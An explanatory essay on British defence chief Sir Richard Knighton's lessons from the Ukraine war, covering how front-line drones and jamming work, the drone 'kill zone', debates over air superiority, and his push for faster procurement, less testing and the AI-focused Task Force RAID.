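# Sir Richard Knighton on the lessons of the war in Ukraine: drones, mass and adaptation

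## Who Knighton is and how drones are used in Ukraine

Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton has been Chief of the Defence Staff (CDS), the professional head of the British armed forces, since September 2025. He is an engineer who made his career in the Royal Air Force (RAF). In 2019 he was deputy chief of the defence staff for military capability, responsible for fitting the forces' equipment plans to their budget. In 2023 he became the first engineer to serve as Chief of the Air Staff, the head of the RAF.

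Knighton gave his first speech to the British defence industry as Chief of the Defence Staff (CDS) on 10 September 2025 at DSEI, a London arms fair (Army Technology, 2025). He lectured at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, that December, and has also given evidence to Parliament. In August 2026 he published an essay on the future of warfare in the Heywood Quarterly, a British journal on government, drawing on a visit to the Ukrainian front. Throughout, he takes lessons from the war but denies that Britain should plan to fight the way Ukraine does.

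Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By the time Knighton took office, the war had slowed to what Army Technology described as a grinding contest of attrition, with trench systems like those of the First World War, even though both armies were using huge numbers of small drones. Understanding his lessons requires some knowledge of how those drones work and how often they fail.

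### Finding a target, hitting it and jamming the drone

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board, but most drones at the front still have a human pilot, who steers by radio from a dugout or cellar some kilometres away. An autonomous drone flies at least part of its mission, such as the last seconds of an attack, without a human steering it.

An attack usually starts with a reconnaissance drone, often a small quadcopter like the ones photographers buy. It hovers or circles over the enemy's positions and streams video to a command post. Someone there spots a soldier, a gun or a truck and marks it on a digital map. A commander then picks a weapon to hit it with.

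That weapon is often an FPV ("first-person view") drone. The pilot wears goggles or watches a screen that shows what the drone's camera sees, and flies it into the target with an explosive charge attached. The drone is lost whether or not it destroys the target. A bomber drone is bigger, drops its load from above and flies home to be used again. Russia also has the Lancet, a winged attack drone with a more powerful charge. In the BBC's *Ukraine thrown into war's bleak future as drones open new battlefront*, Ukrainian soldiers say the Russians tend to keep it for larger targets such as armoured vehicles and infantry positions. The reconnaissance drone stays overhead, so the command post can see at once whether the strike worked and decide whether another is needed. A strike can follow the first sighting within minutes, even against a moving vehicle.

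The drone's weak point is its radio link. The pilot's commands travel to the drone on one frequency and the video travels back on another. If the video fails, the pilot can't see where the drone is going, and if the command link fails, the pilot can't steer it. Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequency the enemy uses, so that the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. It is one part of electronic warfare, which also includes deceiving, intercepting and locating the enemy's radio, radar and navigation signals.

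A bit of arithmetic shows why even a small jammer can protect a truck. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. With similar antennas, the strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal, measured at the drone, is therefore roughly

(jammer power ÷ pilot's transmitter power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose the pilot has a one-watt transmitter 10 km away and the truck carries a ten-watt jammer. When the drone is 1 km from the truck, the jamming at its receiver is already 1,000 times stronger than the commands. At 100 metres it is 100,000 times stronger. Radio coding can recover commands from a lot of noise, so the drone may keep flying for some of that last kilometre, but this becomes less likely as it gets closer. Hills and buildings also help the defender, because a drone that dives towards the ground often drops out of its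 pilot's line of sight and loses its video even without a jammer.

The attacker can get around jamming in several ways, the cheapest of which is to change frequency. A jammer covers only certain bands, and spreading its power over ten times as many frequencies leaves only a tenth as much for each. So drone makers move to bands the enemy does not yet cover, the enemy builds jammers for those bands, and the makers move again, sometimes within weeks.

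Some drones are controlled through fibre-optic cable instead of radio. The cable, a hair-thin glass fibre, unreels from a spool on the drone and carries commands and video as light. Without a radio signal, defenders can't jam the drone or trace the signal to the pilot. But the spool's weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry, the fibre's length limits its range, and the fibre can snag or snap. Defenders try to stop these drones with nets strung over roads, shotguns or other drones.

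The third answer is automatic guidance for the end of the flight. The pilot selects the target on the screen while the link still works, and onboard software then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it. Jamming no longer matters much over the last few hundred metres, where the defender's advantage is greatest. The software can still lose its target behind smoke or trees, or follow the wrong object.

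Long-range drones can also be controlled by satellite. Knighton gives the example of Russia, which until recently steered long-range drones over Ukraine through Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Russia's use of these drones fell sharply after it lost access to Starlink, according to the summary of Knighton's essay in *Британський генерал відвідав «зону смерті» в Україні* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site Glavcom.

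### The kill zone

Thousands of these drones over one front line create the kill zone, the belt in which drones find and attack almost anything that moves. Parker (2026) described it as 30 km wide and 1,200 km long in *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine ‘kill zone’*, a report for The Times on Knighton's visit. That is 36,000 square kilometres, an area somewhat larger than Belgium.

The width affects daily life more than the length does. In August 2025, The Irish Times (2025) reported, a reconnaissance platoon of Ukraine's 54th Mechanised Brigade lived in a bungalow about 40 km from Russian lines and took turns in dugouts 8 km from them. Travelling between the two was the most dangerous part of the job. One soldier said that everyone now wanted to be a drone pilot because it was better than assaulting trenches, but that it was no safer, since the Russians targeted pilots first.

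Supplies have to make the same trip, including the drones themselves, which are trucked through the kill zone before anyone can fly them. The journalist David Kirichenko rode on one run with a drone battalion of Ukraine's 110th Separate Mechanized Brigade. *Inside Ukraine’s Kill Zone, Where Drones Hunt Everything That Moves* (Kirichenko, 2026) presents the run as an ordinary part of soldiers' days. The driver loaded a pickup with FPV drones and explosives and set off after midnight, in almost complete darkness. In another account of the run, Kirichenko noted that the truck carried a jammer against incoming FPVs.

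Conditions are worse for the infantry. In March 2025, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) described soldiers pinned in their shelters for weeks, and wounded men dying because drones targeted the vehicles that came to evacuate them. Armoured vehicles and old-style massed assaults had lost much of their role. There is no sign of the pressure easing. In Engelsberg Ideas' *A debrief with Ukraine's soldiers* (2026), soldiers back from the front in October 2026 still described a vast space policed by drones.

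The Irish Times gave an estimate that FPV drones alone cause 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, writing in February 2025, credited small drones with 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Casualties and equipment losses are different measures, so the two figures support each other less than they seem to. Drones may also be credited with losses that other weapons helped cause, because an FPV carries a camera and can record itself burning a tank that a mine had already stopped and artillery had forced the crew to leave. Those other weapons remain important. UNITED24 Media's *Seven Days Inside the Killzone*, a report from two Ukrainian brigades in Donetsk, lists glide bombs (ordinary aircraft bombs fitted with wings) and ground robots alongside FPVs as defining features of the fighting there.

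Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones never reached their target, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. A unit therefore has to launch an average of two and a half to five drones for each one that arrives, and an armoured vehicle often survives the first hit.

This is tolerable because the drones are cheap. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year for a little over 110 billion hryvnias, or roughly $600 each. At that price, getting one drone to its target costs roughly $1,500 to $3,000 in drones. Even if it took ten arrivals to destroy a tank worth several million dollars, the drones would cost far less than the tank. This calculation leaves out the pilots, who are much harder to replace.

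Only very large production can sustain such waste. Ukraine's government put its 2024 output at about 2.2 million drones of all types, and Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million that year. Both figures come from governments at war, which have strong reason to overstate their output, and neither separates cheap quadcopters from long-range attack drones. The figures are also old by the standards of this war. They are good enough to show that each side makes drones on the scale of millions a year, but not which side is ahead in late 2026.

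### What Knighton saw near Pokrovsk

Knighton visited Ukraine in the summer of 2026. In July he met its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, and acting defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, to discuss uncrewed systems, Glavcom reported. The resulting essay is most concrete about the front, but it also covers cyberattacks (more than 90,000 Russian ones on the British defence ministry in two years), Russian and Chinese tests of satellites that can seize other satellites and, more speculatively, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match the full range of human abilities.

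His first stop was a command post of the 425th Assault Regiment, which was fighting for the eastern city of Pokrovsk. According to Parker's retelling of the essay, the post took up about half a dozen rooms of a civilian building in the countryside northwest of the city. The soldiers were young men who had been fighting since February 2022, and some had been decorators or van drivers before that. They followed the battle on digital maps and live video from drones over the city. Some of those drones searched for the enemy, while others attacked positions or destroyed Russian drones.

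Some of the pictures came from Russian drones. The regiment had intercepted the video they were sending by radio to their pilots, and Knighton called the grainy footage "a real-time window to the battle". Jamming a drone stops one attack, while intercepting its video can show the defender what the enemy is looking at, and so who needs to take cover. A side that can do both has to choose, because a jammed drone may stop sending anything useful. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable are protected from both jamming and interception.

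An unmarked car then took him to a secret headquarters of the Unmanned Systems Force, the branch of Ukraine's military devoted to drones. Parker puts it a little further from the front than the first site, while Glavcom puts it closer, inside the kill zone. Screens stacked four or five high against the wall showed drones working at longer range across many kilometres of the Donetsk front. Off-duty pilots slept in Japanese-style pods just outside the operations room.

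Here Knighton watched a system for checking and rewarding kills. Each drone's camera records its attack, and the crew uploads the video to an internal network, where someone independent of the crew assesses it. A big screen shows the running total of confirmed Russian deaths for that day, week and month. The total rose by eight in the two hours he was in the building.

Each kind of target, such as an artillery piece, a radar or a person, is worth a set number of points. An operator who hits one earns the points and can exchange them for new drones on a closed website that looked and felt to Knighton like any other online shop.

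Armies have always struggled with inflated claims, and a recording that a third party checks is much better evidence than a pilot's word. The points also move drones towards the crews that get results with them, so supply officers don't have to guess who should receive them. Whoever sets the point values can influence what crews look for, and raising the value of a radar will send crews looking for radars. The system could also go wrong if crews pursued whatever earned the most points on film and neglected dull work such as watching a quiet road. The total on the wall counts confirmed kills but not the drones used to achieve them, so the eight deaths Knighton saw recorded do not show how many attempts had failed that afternoon.

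Knighton admired the Ukrainians' resolve, but the system made him uncomfortable. Parker is not quite consistent about why, first citing the system's likeness to a game and later the glamour it gives to killing. These worries differ, because someone bothered by the likeness to a game might want the points and the shop removed, while someone bothered by the glamour might object more to the scoreboard. Neither Parker nor Glavcom reports Knighton asking Ukraine to give up any part of the system.

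## Whether Britain would fight the way Ukraine does

Knighton says Britain should not have to fight the way Ukraine does, because of control of the air, which means being able to use the airspace while denying it to the enemy, at least for a time and in one area. Russia and Ukraine each have large numbers of truck-mounted radars and anti-aircraft missiles, and enough of these have survived that neither side's jets can circle over the front attacking guns, lorries and headquarters. Neither army can therefore clear a path for a big advance, so both have dug in. If the lack of air control explains the trenches and the kill zone, an alliance with a much better air force might escape both. A better air force would help much less if drones would have created the kill zone anyway.

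### Knighton's argument

Knighton still ran the air force when he gave the RAF's *CAS Lord Trenchard Memorial Speech* (2024) at RUSI in November 2024. He said Ukraine was a reminder of what war becomes when neither side can gain effective control of the air. Western forces had enjoyed that control throughout his career, "at least above about ten thousand feet", but would now have to fight for it. As an example, he said no shield could protect Ukraine from tens of thousands of glide bombs, so it needed to hit the aircraft that dropped them.

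In his July 2025 *Chief of the Air Staff speech at Global Air & Space Chiefs' Conference*, Knighton called Ukraine "a 19th Century war, fought with 20th Century tactics and 21st Century weapons" and warned his audience not to imagine that they would fight that way. He didn't explain why he chose those centuries, and the description is more useful as a warning than as an account of the war's history.

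He illustrated the alternative with Tom Clancy's novel *Red Storm Rising*, in which NATO has to break through a dense belt of Soviet air defences and loses more than a dozen of its most advanced aircraft on the first mission. Knighton said that NATO had enough aircraft in the 1980s to absorb such losses, but that today the other services would have to help. Satellites would locate targets and check the damage, cyberattacks would disrupt the enemy's command systems, and ships and ground troops would attack some of the air defences. The resulting control of the air might be brief and local, but other forces could exploit it.

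Knighton admitted that he did not know how NATO would command such an operation, because its headquarters divide the work by service and by region. NATO's land commander believed that the army alone should deal with the defences of Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Knighton replied that nobody had tested this, but much of his own plan is untested too.

Two months later, in *Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton speech at DSEI* (2025), he compared Ukraine to the trenches of the First World War and said that the war's remarkable technical advances had not been decisive for either side. Drones can still matter in such a war, because two armies with similar drones can cancel out each other's advantage, and an army without any could lose badly.

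He concluded that Britain should ideally deter a war by being able to win it quickly and decisively with the forces it has. If a quick win proved impossible, it had to be ready to keep fighting and to adapt faster than the enemy. He returned to deterrence in June 2026, in *Chief of the Defence Staff's Closing Keynote at Land Warfare Conference 2026*, calling for forces that can demonstrably stop an adversary from achieving its aim. But he concedes quite a lot by providing for a long war, because preparing for years of fighting and adapting means preparing for something like what Ukraine has been through.

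### The air defences that Russia didn't find

In his *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), Knighton said that Russia failed to win air superiority partly because Ukraine moved and hid its air defences in the days before the invasion. He said the United States had since used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, to find and strike targets in Iran faster than a traditional headquarters might have managed. He argued that with a tool like that in 2022, Russia might have had the chance to destroy Ukraine's air defences and change the course of the war.

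The argument depends on timing. Suppose a missile battery moves every six hours, and the enemy takes a day to search new satellite images and radio intercepts, identify the battery and pass its position to a bomber. The battery will have moved by the time the bomber strikes. If the search takes only an hour, the bomber could hit the battery before it moves.

This supports Knighton's view that the stalemate was not inevitable. Justin Bronk, RUSI's airpower specialist, also stresses the survival of Ukraine's air defences. In RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026), he writes that Russia's failure to suppress them left most of its tactical fighters unable to meaningfully affect the ground war.

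It can't show that faster targeting would have been enough. Software can't find a launcher that no sensor has detected, and knowing its position is useless without a weapon that can reach it in time. In his July 2025 speech, Knighton also gave a different reason for Russia's early failure: its forces worked separately and often jammed or fired on their own side. An air force that poorly coordinated might have wasted even a perfect list of targets. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026), Noah Sylvia finds that AI has mattered less to Ukraine's operational successes than connecting its systems and data.

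In a war with Russia, NATO would be the side hunting for hidden launchers. If moving launchers saved Ukraine's air defences in 2022, it could save Russia's too. Russian crews have also had more than four years of practice at surviving.

### Barrons and Edward Stringer on which lessons transfer

The retired General Sir Richard Barrons and two others wrote the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), which the British government published in June 2025. That month Barrons told MPs, in the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), that Britain and NATO "would not fight a war like Ukraine has to fight war". Ukraine has to fight that way because it began the war with a small force of outmatched Soviet-era fighter jets, a disadvantage NATO would not have.

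Barrons also expected counter-drone technology to shift the balance back against drones. He noted that armies learned to counter roadside bombs, and that the advantage has moved back and forth between tanks and anti-tank missiles. He thought drones would remain vital but would not be a "magic bullet". An army that bought Ukraine's current drones in bulk could end up with a large stock of obsolete ones.

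Eighteen months later, his forecast has only partly come true. Ukraine now shoots down many long-range drones with cheap guns and interceptors, but small drones still dominate the front.

In July 2026 Barrons told the Defence Committee that it was "absolutely wrong" to model British forces on either Ukraine or Iran, because each war has its own geography and limits (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He would start from Britain's jobs in NATO, such as guarding the North Atlantic and supplying a reserve corps for the alliance's supreme commander. This is his best argument, because an FPV pilot can do little to help a frigate hunt submarines.

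Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly, a serving officer, made the same case to the committee. She said comparisons with Ukraine needed care because Britain operates under NATO, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK would fight wars differently to Ukraine MPs told*.

Air Marshal Edward Stringer, a retired RAF officer now at the think tank Policy Exchange, gave evidence to the Defence Committee on the future of warfare in February 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He said he was staggered that officers still answered questions about drones by saying they wouldn't fight like the Ukrainians, which he called "a very complacent and rather arrogant statement". He said the next war would involve much of what is happening in Ukraine, adapted to other places, though he did not claim it would look exactly the same.

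More seriously, he accused people in the Ministry of Defence of picking the lessons that suited their favourite programmes. He wanted an independent, non-military commission to study the war instead, including its lessons about industry, railways and national mobilisation.

The other two witnesses that day partly supported him. Sir Hew Strachan, a historian of war, agreed that Britain would try to avoid a long war of attrition but said whether it could was "a rather different question". He also thought the drone debate had distracted people from other problems, such as Ukraine's lack of an effective conscription system.

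Keith Dear, who runs the AI company Cassi, said the sceptics kept changing their position, first claiming that drones didn't matter and then that they mattered only as helpers for large crewed machines. He pointed out that in 2025 AI could do tasks that take a person an hour, and that if this length doubled every four months, AI could do a full working year's task by 2029. The arithmetic is right, since eleven doublings turn one hour into about 2,000, roughly a working year. But the length of task an AI can finish is weak evidence about whether a drone can recognise a camouflaged gun through smoke. If Dear is right about drones as well, jamming their radio links and hunting their pilots will become less useful, and the kill zone will be harder for any air force to break.

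Similar complaints have come from outside Britain. In *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan*, James Andreasen (2026), an American who lived in Kyiv and watched how Ukrainians used drones, concluded that the US Army would struggle in this kind of fight. The Australian general Mick Ryan asked for "less arrogance and a little more humility" in an interview of that title by Stepanenko (2026). Novelly (2026) reports in *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how* that Air Chief Marshal Johnny Stringer (not Edward Stringer), a serving NATO deputy commander, wants the alliance to learn how Ukraine can build five million drones in a year.

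The evidence on whether Edward Stringer's charge applies to Knighton is mixed. Knighton's 2024 lecture moves from control of the air to the case for better Typhoons, F-35s and a new crewed fighter. Drawing that lesson from a land war invites suspicion because he is an airman, though the lesson could still be correct even if it suits the RAF. He has also said repeatedly that Britain has much to learn from Ukraine about adapting, which is hardly dismissive.

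### Would air superiority break the kill zone?

Bronk makes the strongest case that Britain would fight very differently, in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025). He argues that Ukraine came to depend on drones largely because it ran short of soldiers, ammunition and conventional equipment. In the first two years it inflicted devastating defeats on Russia with massed artillery, anti-tank missiles and well-motivated infantry. Many Ukrainian commanders still prize anti-tank missiles and special anti-tank shells, which are quicker to use than FPV drones and destroy vehicles more reliably. Drones inflict losses on troops whom minefields, artillery and missiles have already forced to spread out. Russia would cope with drones more easily if it did not also face those weapons.

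Bronk would rather NATO spent its money on breaking through Russia's air defences so that jets could drop ordinary guided bombs, which cost $20,000 to $30,000 each. If it takes ten arriving FPVs to destroy a tank, as in the earlier example, the drones cost $15,000 to $30,000, about the same as one bomb. A jet has the advantage of being able to drop several bombs in one sortie, but the bomb's price doesn't include the jet or the dangerous campaign against the air defences that has to come first.

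Shortages also explain Ukraine's choices better than they explain Russia's. Russia has larger forces and a far bigger air force, yet it makes drones by the million and, according to Bronk's RUSI article, has even more of them than Ukraine. Shortages therefore can't fully explain the reliance on drones, but the lack of control of the air still could, since neither side has it.

The air war this year provides a partial test. Bronk wrote for RUSI in the summer that Russian Su-34 jets drop hundreds of heavy glide bombs a week, some of them on hidden drone teams. The jets release the bombs about 70 km behind their own lines, where the missiles on Ukraine's F-16s can't effectively reach them. Ukrainian drone crews already work under regular air attack, and the kill zone is still there. This somewhat supports Edward Stringer's view, but it isn't conclusive, because bombing from that distance is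 much less effective than keeping an aircraft overhead to watch for the next drone pilot to come out of a cellar.

Height is a further problem for Knighton's argument. Ukraine's F-16s have shot down more than 2,500 long-range drones and decoys, but using missiles for this used up stocks and flying hours faster than Ukraine could sustain. Ground teams with guns and cheap interceptors do the job more efficiently. A quadcopter at treetop height is an even worse target for a jet. The control that Western air forces used to have above ten thousand feet would let NATO bomb drone factories, depots and the trucks that carry drones to the front. That should reduce the number of drones over time, but it would not clear them from the lowest few hundred metres of air on the first day.

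The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that even long-range drones are more than cheap cruise missiles, because an operator can watch through them and choose a new target in flight. That makes them useful to any army, whether or not it controls the air, though it doesn't show how many would survive under hostile jets. Jack Watling of RUSI takes a position in between, calling drones critical but saying they need to work with other capabilities (Forces News, *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield*).

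Both sides of the argument also cite Israel's twelve-day campaign in June 2025, which won it control of the air over Iran. Bronk says small drones and special forces opened the way for far more powerful jets. For Edward Stringer, the lesson was that Israel combined conventional aircraft with drones, cyberattacks and intelligence, which he doesn't see in British planning. They agree about what happened and differ mainly in emphasis. Neither man thinks drones have made air forces obsolete, and the campaign is good evidence that they haven't.

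The 2026 war with Iran was less encouraging for air forces. Barrons told the Defence Committee that the United States was hitting 1,000 targets a day, but American and Gulf forces still fired so many Patriot interceptors at Iranian missiles and drones that supplies ran short around the world. In Politico's *5 ways the Iran war shows NATO is not ready to fight Russia* (2026), Bronk warned that Russian drone production could leave NATO without its best air defence missiles within weeks. He also said that Europe alone could devastate Russian forces in the field if it won air superiority over the area. Both statements can be true, and NATO might run out of those missiles before it won air superiority. But this evidence concerns long-range strikes and does not show whether jets could protect infantry from FPV pilots a few kilometres away.

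*Drone Warfare And Officer Training* argues that NATO's doctrine matters less than whether Russia would confront it with a war like Ukraine's, and that NATO might not be able to impose its own way of fighting. Russian schools are already teaching drone skills to teenagers. Even if Knighton is right about why the front froze, British soldiers could spend the first days or weeks of a war facing the same drones while they wait for the air campaign to succeed. Bronk accepts this, and wants no NATO army to enter such a war without good counter-drone defences. His RUSI colleague Robert Tollast worries about a critical shortage of NATO's own drones in The National's *West poorly equipped for future drone wars* (2025).

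Britain also has few forces with which to win quickly. In the lecture of November 2024, Knighton counted seven Typhoon squadrons and two F-35 squadrons, with a third F-35 squadron to come. If Britain lost a dozen jets on the first mission, as happens in Clancy's novel, it would lose roughly a squadron. The reserve corps that NATO wants from Britain currently amounts to about two brigades, Barrons said in July 2026, and its new tank is still a couple of years away.

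The question would be settled if an army that controlled the air attacked an enemy with thousands of FPVs and well-hidden pilots. Knighton and Barrons would be largely right if the attacker's losses to drones collapsed once its jets could fly freely, and Edward Stringer would be if those losses barely fell. A smaller test may soon be possible in Ukraine, where Swedish Gripen fighters with longer-range missiles should arrive in early 2027 and may push the Su-34s back. If glide bombs then became rarer, researchers could compare the losses of Ukrainian drone crews, and the number of targets they hit, before and after the change to see how much even distant airpower holds drones back.

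NATO could also test such claims itself. In 2025 Knighton called for a large European training area where armies, navies and air forces could do this together. He said aviation agencies and airlines had found the idea of using North Sea airspace too difficult, but Sweden and Finland had room and were keen to help. The exercise would be most useful if the opposing side were allowed to hide its launchers, fly as many FPV drones as it liked, and win.

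## How quickly Britain can change its equipment

Speed is the lesson from Ukraine that Knighton repeats most often. In his RAF lecture of November 2024, he described the adaptation cycle, the time it takes for the enemy to counter a new weapon and for the weapon's users to answer that counter. Ukrainians had told him that the cycle could be as short as three weeks, and that they developed the answer alongside the weapon itself.

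Suppose a drone maker expects the Russians to jam its control frequency within weeks. Its engineers build a second radio for another frequency before the first drone flies, and keep it away from the front so the Russians can't study its signal. When the jamming starts, the factory swaps the radio. A maker that started work on a second radio only then might spend the whole next cycle sending out drones that don't reach their targets.

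Three weeks is the fast end of the range, and Knighton based it on conversations rather than a count of how long such changes usually take. It applies to radios, software and tactics, but not to ships' hulls, which take longer to redesign and don't need to change that quickly.

Speed doesn't guarantee a lasting lead either. In his December RUSI lecture, *Chief of the Defence Staff speech* (2025), Knighton said he had talked to Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, about how Russia was learning from the war and narrowing Ukraine's advantage in drones. This is awkward for his claim at London Tech Week six months later that free societies can innovate better than any top-down authoritarian system, because Russia has such a system and was catching up.

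### What slows Britain down

At DSEI in September 2025, Knighton said that British defence had spent 25 years making its systems leaner, adding process and seeking more assurance (evidence that equipment is safe and works as promised). He said it had "prioritised cost and perfection over time". He singled out firm-price contracts, in which the ministry and a company agree the product and the price in advance. If the enemy changes its jammers halfway through a drone contract, the company must still deliver the drone originally agreed unless the two sides negotiate a change.

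In January 2026 Knighton told the Defence Committee that the ministry had tried to push risk onto companies, which had then tried to protect themselves from it. The MP Fred Thomas suggested that officials had no incentive to take risks either, because a company might sue them and a failure might hurt their careers. Knighton agreed that the culture had to change, but said the system did take some risks, because otherwise it would not have some of its problems.

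Knighton's first remedy is open architectures, in which the ministry would make the connections between a system's parts available to other firms so that a newcomer's radio or sensor could fit without a redesign. He warned that the large contractors might find this uncomfortable, and gave the RAF's StormShroud drone as an example of old and new firms working together. He also wants contracts to specify outcomes. The ministry might ask for a way to get lorries down a road watched by drones, rather than for a jammer of a certain weight and frequency range, and let companies propose jammers, guns or nets.

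New firms would need to make money from this, he said, because "we can't put our faith in the venture capital fairy". They would also need to work directly with soldiers. The week before, he had seen soldiers at a Ukrainian factory testing the equipment and asking for changes.

These remedies would move risk back to the ministry. Under a firm-price contract, one company is usually responsible for the whole system. If the ministry puts one firm's radio and another's software into a third firm's drone and the drone crashes, each firm can blame the others. The ministry would need enough engineers of its own to find the cause. Under contracts for outcomes, someone must also check the outcome. In peacetime that means a realistic trial, but Knighton wants less testing.

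### How much testing to give up

In the 2024 lecture, Knighton said that to keep pace in a future war, Britain would have to "do less testing and live with lower standards of assured performance and quality". The RAF had compared the speed of technological change, safety margins and methods of evaluation in past wars with its own today.

A made-up example shows when he would be right. Suppose a drone unit has a new radio that the enemy will be able to jam in 21 days, and enough pilots to launch 100 drones a day. A three-day check leaves 18 days of use. If 40 per cent of the drones arrive, about the best that Ukrainian FPV units managed in the figures given earlier, 720 drones reach their targets. A 14-day test finds more faults and raises the arrival rate to 80 per cent, but it leaves only seven days of use, so 560 drones arrive and the unit does less damage.

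If the enemy took a year to respond, about 28,000 of the thoroughly tested drones would arrive, compared with 14,500 of the quickly checked ones. The habits Knighton criticises made sense against enemies who adapted slowly. In the three-week case, the quick check also uses up 1,800 drones instead of 700, so an army that tests less has to be able to produce more drones.

The example treats every failure as a miss, but some failures are much worse. Knighton took the word "risk-sensible" from Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the 2006 explosion that killed all 14 people on board an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave found that a badly flawed safety review had missed the danger, and his report led to a new regulator for military aviation. Knighton thinks the current aviation rules already give the responsible officers a lot of freedom to balance risks, and he wants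 them to use it.

More recently, vibrations in the Army's Ajax armoured vehicle put soldiers in hospital, according to The Aviationist's *The UK's £298B Defence Investment Plan At A Glance* (2026), and the Army resumed trials only in April 2026. Ajax had been in development for well over a decade by then, so a slow programme does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

The case for less testing is strongest where a failure destroys only the equipment, as when a cheap FPV drone loses its signal and falls in a field. An unreliable fuse could kill the crew loading it, and faulty guidance software could steer a drone into a friendly truck, so those parts should be tested properly even if that takes most of a cycle. Sending new drones out in small batches would also help, because a fault in the first few hundred would not ground the whole stock.

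Knighton hopes AI will ease the problem by speeding up research and testing. He cited the Whittle Laboratory in Cambridge, which is building a laboratory where AI and robots will design, make and test engine technology. Such testing should help most where engineers can reproduce the conditions of use. They cannot, for example, test a drone against a Russian jammer that nobody has detected yet.

### Forces for today and factories for a long war

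At DSEI, Knighton said Britain had to build forces fast enough to deter Russia over the next few years and, at the same time, build an industrial system that could invent, change and mass-produce equipment during a war. When Thomas asked in January whether the ministry was preparing for the next couple of years or for the 2030s, Knighton said it had to do both.

Drones become obsolete quickly, which is a good reason to put more of the drone money into the second task. Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 drones a month, according to the UK Government's June 2026 press release *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. At that rate, a British stockpile of 100,000 would last about 15 days. If it had first sat in a warehouse for two years, the enemy would have had time for about 35 three-week cycles, and many of the radios might be useless on the first day. A factory can fit up-to-date radios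 as it builds each month's drones.

But a factory can't help much in the first week of a war. Motors, airframes and explosives age slowly and still work when the enemy changes frequency. Britain could store those and fit the radios and software late, which is another argument for open architectures.

Knighton told peers in June 2026 that NATO should work out in advance how to turn, for example, a mobile phone factory into a drone factory. In the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), he noted that drones need less sophisticated factories than fighter jets or ships. He did not say how long this would take. The conversion would be much faster if the factory already had the designs, a supply of motors and a few people who had built a drone before.

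Someone also has to pay for capacity that may go unused. At DSEI Knighton was surprised that shareholders weren't investing more, and in December he called progress across Europe "painfully slow". Investors' caution was reasonable, because the ministry had not yet told them what it would buy.

Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director, who runs defence procurement, told the Defence Committee in March 2026 that he would ideally give industry a ten-year signal of demand. That is hard to do when drones can become obsolete in three weeks, because nobody knows which drone Britain will want in 2034. The ministry could pay firms to keep a production line ready for whichever model it needs, but it would then be paying for drones it might never receive.

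### Contracting times and Task Force RAID

The SDR set targets for how quickly the ministry should sign contracts: two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. These periods are about 35, 17 and four times as long as a three-week cycle. The comparison is reasonable for commercial technology, which includes the sort used in small drones, but not for major platforms such as frigates, which should last for decades. Even if the ministry signs a drone contract within three months, the enemy could have changed its jammers four times by then, and the company still has to make and deliver the drones.

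The ministry began to use separate procurement routes for these categories in April 2026. By the end of June, officials had chosen at least one of six faster commercial routes for more than 300 new procurements, according to *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the government's account of what it will fund to carry out the SDR. This count doesn't measure how much time the routes save. In the plan's passage on procurement, the government promises shorter times to contract but gives no figures.

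Knighton's own attempt to go faster is Task Force RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), which he announced at London Tech Week in June 2026 and which reports directly to him. It can recruit outside the standard process, sign contracts without several layers of approval and take blocked decisions straight to senior officials. He gave it four problems:

- combining intelligence from many sources
- mapping radio and radar signals across a battlefield
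- automating military planning, starting with AI agents at the headquarters that runs British operations overseas
- controlling swarms of drones with AI

Knighton admitted that most of these might not sound difficult to his audience of software engineers. He said of the first, "Frankly, we should be doing this already." If the technology exists and the forces still don't have it, the obstacle is the organisation. Exempting a small team from the rules is a sensible way to find out which rules matter.

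He claimed one result at the launch, faster delivery of AI models that detect things underwater, but did not say how much faster. Under the investment plan that followed, the task force gets £100 million over four years and will work in sprints of six to nine months. Each sprint is as long as nine to 13 of the Ukrainian cycles. If the first sprint began at the launch, it should end between December 2026 and March 2027. The plan sets no measurable target for any of the four problems, so it will be hard to judge whether the sprint has succeeded.

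Better evidence that software can change quickly comes from the headquarters for overseas operations. Knighton told peers that it had increased its capacity to manage targets by 900 per cent, or tenfold, by applying existing tools to existing data. He was repeating what the officer in charge had told him, and the figure does not measure how many targets were hit. Still, software can reach every user overnight because, unlike a new drone, it does not have to be built in a factory.

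The MP Lincoln Jopp told Knighton in January that, to respond faster, the Ukrainians had cut out every regulator, the whole defence ministry and the chain of command above the brigade. Knighton replied that Britain was not at war and couldn't simply discard the rules Parliament had made. He pointed to Afghanistan, where British forces had bypassed some of the usual process to counter roadside bombs. They faced a clear threat then, and he admitted that creating the same urgency in peacetime was difficult.

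### What the Defence Investment Plan pays for

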